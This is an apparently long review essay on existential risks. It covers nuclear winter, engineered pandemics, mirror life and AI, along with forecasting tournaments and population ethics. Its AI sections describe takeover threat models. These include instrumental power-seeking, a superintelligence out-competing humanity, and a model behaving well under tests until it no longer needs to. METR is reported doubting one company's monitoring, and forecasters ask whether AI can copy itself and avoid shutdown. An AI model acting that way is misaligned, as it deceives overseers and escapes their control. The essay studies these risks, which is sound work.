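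Nobody has built self-replicating nanomachines. In 2004 Eric Drexler, whose earlier work had made the idea famous, and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturing with atomic precision would not need free-living machines that copy themselves. Biotechnology and AI have since advanced quickly, and ÓhÉigeartaigh gives nanotechnology only a sentence in his 2025 review. Bostrom ranked nanotechnology as the top danger in 2002, and it is now rarely discussed. That is some reason for caution about today's rankings, though AI and engineered pathogens were already in his top five.

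### Nuclear war

A large nuclear war could kill many more people through hunger than through the explosions. The heat of each explosion starts fires kilometres away, and the blast starts more. If there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, which drives a column of smoke high into the air.

Rain and other processes clear soot from the lower atmosphere within weeks. In the stratosphere, where there is no rain and air mixes slowly between levels, soot can remain for years. It blocks sunlight and damages the ozone layer. The land cools quickly, rainfall changes within about two weeks, and crops fail.

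Lili Xia and colleagues published the usual benchmark for the resulting famine in 2022. They put six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, into models of the climate, crops and fisheries. They then estimated how many people would starve by the end of the second year if countries stopped trading food:

- With 5 million tonnes, from a limited war between India and Pakistan, about 255 million people would starve.
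- With 47 million tonnes, from a much larger war between the same countries, the figure is about 2.5 billion.
- With 150 million tonnes, from a war between the United States and Russia, it is more than 5 billion. About 360 million would die in the attacks themselves.

How much a nuclear war would cool the climate depends heavily on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, and modelling teams disagree about that amount. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a burning urban area and found that little soot rose that high. Alan Robock and other nuclear winter researchers replied that the simulated area contained too little fuel and that the simulation was too short. In 2020 a team at another weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, simulated fires with several densities of fuel. With little fuel, the smoke stayed low and soon disappeared, but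 with much more, it rose high enough to cool the climate for years. Part of the dispute is therefore about how much fuel the targeted cities contain.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by Congress, didn't settle the dispute. The committee ran no models of its own and gave no estimate of cooling or deaths. It proposed four scenarios for others to model, with warhead counts of 2,000, 400, 150 and one. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, but the world had only about 12,500 warheads of all kinds in 2023, down from more than 70,000 in the 1980s. Some also assumed that countries would use all their warheads, though about half is more likely.

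The committee found the largest uncertainties in the fires and in how people would respond. Researchers have poor data on how much flammable material modern cities contain, and the cities that burned in the Second World War may be a poor guide because building materials have changed. Errors also accumulate at each step in estimating the effects, from the explosion to the harvest. Because arsenals are smaller, a war would probably produce less soot than the most extreme studies assumed, but uncertainty about the fires does not justify expecting a mild outcome.

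Even five billion deaths would be far from extinction. If 99.9% of people died, about eight million would be left, roughly as many as lived on Earth before farming. Hunger would also be uneven. In Xia and colleagues' model, Australia could still feed itself on wheat after the largest war. Most of the soot would be gone after about a decade, so the survivors would face some terrible years but not a permanent winter.

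ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, and the Lancet Commission also judged the probability low. But a world recovering from such a war might be unable to deal with a second danger, such as an approaching asteroid. The survivors might also fail to rebuild. The National Academies' committee did not examine radioactive fallout, so its review is incomplete.

### Engineered pandemics

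Natural diseases have killed enormous numbers of people but are unlikely to cause human extinction. By one estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. But disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. To kill everyone, a disease would have to reach nearly every human population and be almost always fatal, or make nearly everyone infertile. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could do this on its own.

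An engineered disease could be worse than a natural one because natural selection favours pathogens that spread, whether or not they kill. A disease that quickly disables its victims often has fewer chances to infect others. Someone designing a weapon would not be limited to what natural selection favours, and could look for combinations of traits that rarely occur in nature or release several diseases at once.

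People might also create something dangerous without meaning to. Bostrom's example is a team of Australian researchers who were trying to develop a contraceptive for controlling mice but instead made a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus doesn't affect humans. The team quickly published the result in the open literature, and Bostrom doubted that anyone could keep such knowledge contained, however dangerous it was.

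The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development of biological weapons, though major powers have had large programmes in the past and some may have secret ones now. Small groups are a newer worry, because the cost and expertise required to make these weapons are falling. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to kill everyone except its own few thousand members, tried to make an anthrax weapon and carried out deadly attacks with nerve agents. Such groups are very rare, but one with the right capabilities could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

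In 2023 Anjali Gopal and colleagues described two kinds of pandemic that might bring down civilisation. A "wildfire" pandemic would spread so fast that food, water, power and policing broke down. Protective equipment for essential workers would help against this. In a "stealth" pandemic, most people would be infected before anyone noticed, and routine monitoring for unknown pathogens would help. Both measures are in the programme that Shulman and Thornley costed.

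Extinction would still require the disease to reach people on remote islands and in other isolated places, who could turn visitors away once they knew about it. A stealth pandemic might reach such places before people there knew about it, though probably not all of them. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie call the probability of extinction from an engineered disease extremely low, while Ord considers an existential catastrophe from such a disease fairly likely by the standards of the field. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a disease would be most likely to cause extinction in combination with other disasters.

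### Mirror life

Isolation might not protect people from mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules. The Lancet Commission left these organisms out of its count. Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Natural proteins use almost exclusively left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all these molecules at once, so mirror life could come only from a laboratory.

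The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains why mirror bacteria could be so dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, and might not recognise mirror-image ones. The viruses and other predators that keep natural bacteria in check might not be able to attack them either. Mirror bacteria could then infect people, animals and plants while also multiplying in the environment like an invasive species. An ordinary epidemic tends to end when it runs out of people to infect, but bacteria living in soil or water could spread without infected people to carry them. Bostrom worried about nanotechnology for much the same reason.

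In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries, including several who had tried to create mirror bacteria, published a warning in *Science* with a detailed technical report. They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not pose extraordinary dangers. They did not object to individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and could make useful, long-lasting drugs. Chemists can produce these molecules without mirror bacteria, so banning mirror organisms would do little harm to medicine.

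Some scientists thought the warning too gloomy. One critic, quoted by AAI (2025), an association of immunologists, said it gave too little weight to the immune system's capacity to respond, the complex factors that make a microbe harmful, and the large stock of existing drugs. WHO is less optimistic about drugs, because most antibiotics would not fit their mirror-image targets. Scientists could probably develop new drugs and vaccines, but protecting every vulnerable species would likely be impossible. The immune response is harder to predict, because nobody can test it against an organism that doesn't exist. That uncertainty supports the ban, since making the organism to test this could cause the disaster.

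There is still time to act on mirror life. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) reports that scientists might be able to create it in 10 to 30 years. In July 2026, BBC Science Focus knew of no group working on it, although the EU, the United States and China had all funded related projects, some as recently as 2019.

Scientists have agreed on more than governments have:

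- Germany's biosafety committee examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).
- Participants at a 2025 conference in Asilomar, California, signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.
- UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes a biosecurity expert who was disappointed that none had followed.
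- Scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General called for clear "red lines", perhaps set by a dedicated global forum, as United Nations University reports.

In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) banned federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, including, under a footnote, the creation of mirror organisms. Stopping privately funded work would require new legislation. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad definitions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. This objection is much stronger for research on natural pathogens, which already infect people, than for mirror bacteria, which people would need to defend against only if someone made them.

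### Misuse of AI

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the ways AI could contribute to existential risk by who or what is responsible. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause harm. In misalignment, the AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Systemic risks come from the combined effects of many AI systems on society, without anyone intending the result.

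Grey and Segerie warn that AI could let one motivated person do what used to take a team of experts. American officials share this concern about pathogens, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The White House's July policy still permits most purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, and has a group of agencies monitor it.

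Misuse of AI mainly makes existing dangers more likely. A virus designed with AI would still have to reach the last isolated survivors to cause human extinction. But AI could also help a small group take power and keep it permanently, which could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Bostrom suggested in 2002 that whoever controlled the first superintelligence might use it to impose their own values on the world.

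### Loss of control

A superintelligence is an AI that is far better than people at practically every mental task. It might be dangerous without being conscious or hostile. In Bostrom's 2002 example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a giant calculator, killing them in the process. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that more resources and continued operation are useful for many goals, so a capable system might seek both even though nobody asked it to. They stress that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that not every capable AI must seek power.

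Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most alarming version of the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied the problem for decades, and Soares is its president. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers don't write an AI's goals into it. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody understands most of what those numbers do.
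2. A system that behaves well in training may end up wanting something else. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, yet people use contraception and invented sweeteners with no calories.
3. There are very many things a superintelligence could want, and few of them are best achieved by keeping humans alive and free. It could use the Earth's matter and energy for something else, and humans might get in its way or build a rival.
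4. It would win a conflict, because it could find strategies that people would not anticipate.
5. Developers can practise only on systems too weak to take over. Their methods would then have to work the first time on one that could, with no chance to learn from failure.

They conclude that governments should agree to stop the race to superintelligence and enforce the ban worldwide.

William MacAskill gave perhaps the strongest reply in a 2025 review of the book. He argued that training differs from evolution because developers can correct a system in detail, examine its internal workings and observe it in a huge range of situations, including ones designed to tempt it. He also thought Yudkowsky and Soares moved too quickly from imperfect goals to lethal ones, since an AI whose values are slightly wrong might not want to kill anyone. The fifth step is strongest if AI suddenly jumps from harmless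 to overwhelming. If progress is more gradual, developers can learn from each generation's failures and use weaker systems to check stronger ones.

This reply seems right that the book's title is too certain, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. A capable system might recognise a test and behave well until it no longer needed to, in which case good test results would be weak evidence about its goals. Gradual progress helps only if developers have time to act on what they learn, and competing companies may not have that time.

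Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the fourth step in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that intelligence is not the same as power, which depends on what people allow a system to do, and that companies can limit that power with monitoring, restricted permissions and other ordinary safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that because people are widely dispersed and can adapt, anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody could intervene and why no group would survive. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a superintelligence, unlike nuclear winter or a virus, could look for survivors and change its plans when they adapted. That makes the last step to extinction easier to imagine, if the earlier steps happen.

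### What AI can do in late 2026

By December 2026, AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI wrote most of the code at the leading companies. In October, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

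Physical skills lagged behind. In a November test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the best language model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. This offers some reassurance about a takeover by AI alone, but less about one in which AI persuades or pays people to help.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of safeguards or training that had given them good goals.

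METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The low estimate is good evidence against imminent disaster, but companies are working hard to make AI more capable, which would remove the protection that limited capability provides. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem as a gap between what AI can do and people's ability to control it. Neither has an agreed unit of measurement, so nobody can say how wide the gap is. METR's review suggests that control was not yet what kept the risk low at one leading company.

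### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people might also lose control without any AI seizing it. They point out that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI could do all of this work more cheaply, people would lose much of the influence that comes from being needed.

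A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing companies run by AI, and uses AI for its police and administration, could ignore its citizens more safely than one that depends on their work. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison, since some of their rulers have had little need to bargain with taxpayers. The economic and political changes could also reinforce each other, because companies that no longer employed many people might use their wealth to lobby for laws that suited them.

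Each decision to replace people with AI could be sensible on its own, because a company that kept human managers might lose to one that didn't, and a country that slowed the process might fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each AI system obey its owner would not solve the problem.

One objection is that people would still own property, vote and have their own AI advisers, and might well use these to resist if they noticed early enough. Many people already live comfortably without working, on pensions that voters protect. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that laws and property rights are only as secure as the institutions that enforce them, and that those institutions might no longer depend on human support. It is hard to know which view is right, because no society has ever been able to do without most of its people's labour.

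Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating decisions to AI is not in itself an existential catastrophe. It would become one only if people permanently lost any realistic way to take back control. They might then live in comfort for a very long time with no say in their future. Whether that would be nearly as bad as extinction depends on how much of humanity's potential lies in choosing its own future, and Bostrom's definition leaves room for disagreement about that.

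## How far the probability estimates can be trusted

In 2020 Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Two years later, forecasters with good track records put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 1%. Their question was narrower, since Ord's figure also covers catastrophes short of extinction. But even people who answer the same question give very different numbers.

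### The headline numbers

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that estimates of 10% to 20% for total existential risk this century were "fairly typical" among people who had studied the question, and that they relied heavily on subjective judgement. These figures and Ord's predate today's AI systems, so they are best read as a record of past opinion. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest attempt to forecast such risks, also closed a month before ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

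*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey of 272 AI experts, from late 2025. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds, and could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Assuming no new safety measures, they gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But $100 billion in losses, less than Hurricane Katrina caused, was enough to count as a catastrophe, so the survey is little help in estimating the probability of extinction.

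| Date | Source and method | Question | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Informal conference survey | Human extinction by 2100 | 19% |
| 2013 | Bostrom's summary of typical views | Existential risk this century | 10–20% |
| 2020 | Ord's own judgement | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 1 in 6 |
| 2022 | Tournament, median superforecaster | Human extinction by 2100 | 1% |
| 2022 | Tournament, median expert | Human extinction by 2100 | 6% |
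| 2025 | Saeri and colleagues' survey, average | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years | 21.5% |

### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Those predictions were mostly about politics and economics and no more than two years ahead. The other participants were experts on particular dangers or on existential risk in general.

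Participants worked in teams that wrote up their main arguments, and they could revise their forecasts along the way. The institute offered money for accurate forecasts and for persuasive reasons. It couldn't wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so for dates after 2030 it rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast.

"Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left, and "catastrophe" meant that more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. A summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute sets the superforecasters' median forecasts beside Ord's figures:

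| Danger | Existential catastrophe by 2120 (Ord) | Extinction by 2100 (superforecasters) | Catastrophe by 2100 (superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other non-human causes | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 0.05% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 9.05% |

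Ord also gave climate change and other environmental damage about 0.1% each, and unforeseen dangers from human activity about 3%. He and the superforecasters agree that AI is the most likely cause of the worst outcome. They disagree most about engineered pathogens, where his figure is 330 times theirs. The institute asked about pathogens in a separate survey after the tournament because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information, so the forecasts about pathogens were based on less discussion.

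In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. In percentage points, experts and superforecasters differed most on AI. AI experts gave it a 3% chance of causing extinction, eight times the superforecasters' figure, and a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe. The gap on nuclear war was much smaller in percentage points but about as large in proportion. Experts gave it a 0.55% chance of causing extinction, seven times the superforecasters' figure.

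People who think a danger is serious are more likely to become experts on it, which may explain part of the gap. According to figures from the full report, quoted in readers' comments on the announcement, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. But nobody has shown that superforecasters are accurate about new technology or events many decades away.

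The participants who best predicted other people's answers also gave lower estimates of risk. Among superforecasters, the top fifth on this measure put extinction from AI at 0.088%. This would be a good reason to trust the low estimates if people who predict opinions well also predict the future well, but nobody knows whether they do. Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting one another, and that they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

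### Why debate barely narrowed the gap

Few participants changed their minds after four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, since nobody could prove them wrong for decades. People who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

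The format may have made persuasion harder. In comments under the announcement, several participants said that discussion took place in slow written threads, and one remembered often waiting more than a week for a reply.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, who spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

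Both the worried group and the sceptics thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

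The two groups gave surprisingly similar estimates for the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement about the risk by 2100 is therefore about when such an outcome would happen.

Both sides also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But they expected the answer to one of their top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

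### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute has now scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four tests of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

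Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but the typical participant did no better than a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue. Accuracy on these questions was also not clearly related to a person's estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't yet show whose extinction forecasts to trust.

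### Todd's review

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviews more recent forecasts of AI progress, covering 18 months, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

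The largest errors were about mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than a thousand expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Alexander (2026) adds in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, as recently as that summer, leading human and AI forecasters had given this a 5% chance of happening by the end of the year.

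Forecasters have sometimes done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results for 2025. The forecasters expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and it scored 40.7%. Their forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. Alexander reports that some experts doubt that AI is unusually hard to forecast.

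A forecast of extinction from AI combines judgements about when very capable AI will arrive and what it will do to people. Todd's review is mainly relevant to timing. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked how likely extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Superforecasters who decided they had expected AI to progress too slowly might therefore raise their estimates to about 1%, or higher if they now expected AGI well before 2070, but they would probably still be well below the experts.

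Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment yet. This slightly supports the sceptics' view that the world changes more slowly than the technology does. He scored no questions about whether a very capable AI would try to harm people, or whether it would succeed.

### Comparing the methods

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2019), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed how researchers estimate the probability of existential risks. They judged each method by its rigour, how well it handles uncertainty, how easily researchers with few resources can use it, and how useful it is for policy, and concluded that no single method was best. They also collected 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard.

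Counting past impacts works well for estimating asteroid risk, and humanity's long survival sets an upper limit on natural extinction risk. But *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (Baum, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute) points out that the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so counting can't give their probability. Researchers can partly make up for this with models that calculate consequences from known physics, as they do for nuclear winter. These models are much less useful for predicting how likely leaders are to start a war or how survivors would behave.

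A fault tree starts from a disaster and works back through the failures that could cause it. If several failures must all happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, each one assuming that the others have occurred. Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk from AI by 2070 in a similar way, but working forwards. Hadshar lists his steps:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically (65%).
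2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power and do enormous damage, such as more than a trillion dollars' worth (65%).

Multiplying these four numbers gives about 14%. Carlsmith's figure for an existential catastrophe was lower, at 5%. Breaking the problem into steps lets critics see where they disagree, but small changes to each step can change the result a lot. Raising all four numbers by ten percentage points gives 25%, and lowering them by ten gives 6%. The method also leaves out any route to disaster that the analyst hasn't thought of.

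Asking experts is quick and works for any hazard, but the answers depend on who takes part. Tournaments add rewards and scoring. Shortly before the 2022 tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term signs of long-term outcomes are hard to find. *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks* (Tonn and Stiefel, 2013) had found that none of the extinction estimates then in circulation rested on a rigorous method, and most estimates for new technologies still don't.

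### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Very small estimates have a further problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the calculation is sound. The theory behind it could be false, the model could leave something out, or someone could have made an arithmetical mistake. The full probability is

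*P*(disaster) = *P*(sound) × *P*(disaster if sound) + *P*(flawed) × *P*(disaster if flawed).

Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument is flawed. If it is flawed, suppose the chance of disaster is also one in a thousand:

- The sound case contributes about 1 in a billion.
- The flawed case contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million.

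Almost all the risk then comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, and the total is about a thousand times the published figure. This possibility would stop being the main source of risk only if the chance of disaster given a flawed argument were below about one in a million.

Experts can miscalculate because of a false assumption. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American physicists expected an explosion of about six megatons because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The explosion reached 15 megatons.

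Tegmark and Bostrom put the chance of an accelerator disaster at no more than 10⁻¹² a year, but any argument has a far greater chance than that of containing an error. Ord and colleagues made this point using the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. Repeating the calculation helps only if the mistake is in the arithmetic. A separate argument with different assumptions is more reassuring, because the estimate would lose its support only if both arguments were wrong.

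The superforecasters' 0.0001% chance of extinction from AI by 2030 is one in a million, and people are bad at judging probabilities that small. The tournament's organisers wrote on the EA Forum that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but exaggerate them when asked to think about them. In the institute's survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. Superforecasters and experts are probably less sensitive to the wording, though nobody has shown by how much.

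Allowing for error matters less with larger estimates, and it can raise or lower them. Someone who thinks Ord's 10% estimate for AI rests on a flawed argument might replace it with 1% or 30%.

### Whether to publish a single number

One objection to publishing single numbers is that people quote them without their context. Even Saeri and colleagues write that the tournament's forecasters gave AI roughly a 3% chance of causing extinction, although this was the AI experts' median and the superforecasters' median was about an eighth as high. A single figure can also hide disagreement. Averaging the 0.12% and 20% from the 2023 debate gives about 10%, which is neither group's view. And a number like 0.38% looks like a measurement, which could lead a government to rely on it more than the forecasters would.

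The main reply is that anyone who makes a decision already relies on a probability, whether or not they write it down. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that debates in Congress about AI assume the risk is large enough to matter, but that people rarely state the figure they start from. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those of the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

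This is a good argument for using numbers, but it supports publishing a range with reasons just as well as a single figure. The difference between estimates can matter a great deal. Shulman and Thornley's programme breaks even if it lowers the risk of a catastrophe over ten years by about 0.06 percentage points. If the superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction by 2100 is right, the risk is about 0.13% per decade, and the programme would have to remove nearly half of it. If the experts' 6% is right, it would have to remove less than a tenth. Both of these shares are too high, because the programme would also prevent disasters that killed five billion people without causing extinction.

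Other decisions depend less on the exact probability. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, even though they disagreed about how dangerous it is. After the tournament, it asked them to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world that was spending nothing on these risks. The experts still put AI first, but the superforecasters gave more to preventing nuclear war.

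## Whether possible future people should decide priorities

Two people who agree on the probability of every danger could still disagree about how much to spend on preventing extinction, if only one of them counts the people who would never be born. Bostrom's lowest estimate is 10¹⁶ such people, more than a million for each person now alive. If they are not counted, it is much harder to argue that preventing extinction should come before everything else.

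### Why failing to create someone might be no loss

Narveson's slogan, that utilitarians should make people happy but stay neutral about making happy people, comes from asking who is worse off. A swimmer who drowns because nobody throws a rope has lost a life, but when a couple decides not to have a child who would have been happy, nobody has lost anything, since the child never exists. On this view happiness matters because it is good for the people who have it, so it is a mistake to want more people just so that there will be more happiness.

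Common judgements about having children fit this view fairly well. Few people think a couple does wrong by staying childless, however happy their child would have been. But nearly everyone thinks it wrong to conceive a child knowing that it will live for a few years in constant pain. The philosopher Jeff McMahan called this pair of judgements the Asymmetry. Narveson can explain it easily, because the child in pain would exist and have something to complain about.

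The philosopher Johann Frick compares creating people to making promises. People have a reason to keep any promise they make, but no reason to make promises just so that they can keep them. In the same way, he argues, people have a reason to ensure that anyone they create has a good life, but no reason to create people just so that there are more good lives. On his view, people also have a reason not to create a child who would be miserable, just as they have a reason not to make a promise they know they will break.

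### Why extinction could be bad anyway

Someone who accepts all this can still think extinction would be very bad. In a 2017 paper, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considered four reasons why causing it might be wrong: it would prevent future lives, end civilisation and rational life, kill people early or painfully, and distress people who knew it was coming. She is a contractualist, which roughly means she thinks an act is wrong if someone could reasonably object to any principle allowing it. She holds that only actual people can object, so she accepts only the last two reasons. It follows that if everyone freely and calmly chose to have no children, the resulting extinction would wrong nobody.

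Samuel Scheffler thinks extinction would harm the living even if it shortened no one's life. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He expects many people would lose interest in cancer research, political reform and perhaps art, because much of what they do has a point only if other people live on after them. This is a conjecture about psychology, and some people might live much as before. The conjecture is most plausible for projects that take several generations.

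Frick adds that humanity may be valuable in itself, somewhat as a language or a species is. People who want to save a dying language want it to survive and flourish, but they don't usually want it to have as many speakers as possible. Someone could care about humanity in this way and see little reason to fill the galaxies with people.

All three accounts make extinction a grave matter. But like Ord's arguments from the past and from virtue, they don't grow stronger with the number of people who might have lived, so they can't justify sacrificing almost everything else for a tiny reduction in risk.

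### The trouble with leaving future people out

Parfit raised the best-known objection, the non-identity problem. Suppose a country can conserve its resources or use them up. Using them up makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. The choice also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries nobody alive would have existed under the other policy. If their lives are worth living, using up the resources has made none of them worse off, yet it seems clearly the wrong choice.

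Bostrom makes the same point in a footnote to *Astronomical Waste*. Any action with a large effect on the future changes which sperm fertilise which eggs, and therefore who is born, so a strict person-affecting view gives almost no reason to consider anyone not yet conceived. Besides ruling out a duty to create people, the view removes most of the reason to store nuclear waste safely for later centuries, which few of its supporters would accept.

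A natural repair is to stay neutral about whether to create someone, but to prefer the happier life if someone will exist. The philosopher John Broome showed why this is hard to make consistent. Compare three outcomes that are the same for everybody else:

- *A*: a couple has no child.
- *B*: they have a child with a decent life.
- *C*: they have the same child, with an excellent life.

If adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, *B* and *C* are each exactly as good as *A*, and therefore as good as each other. But *C* is better than *B*, because it is better for the child and worse for nobody.

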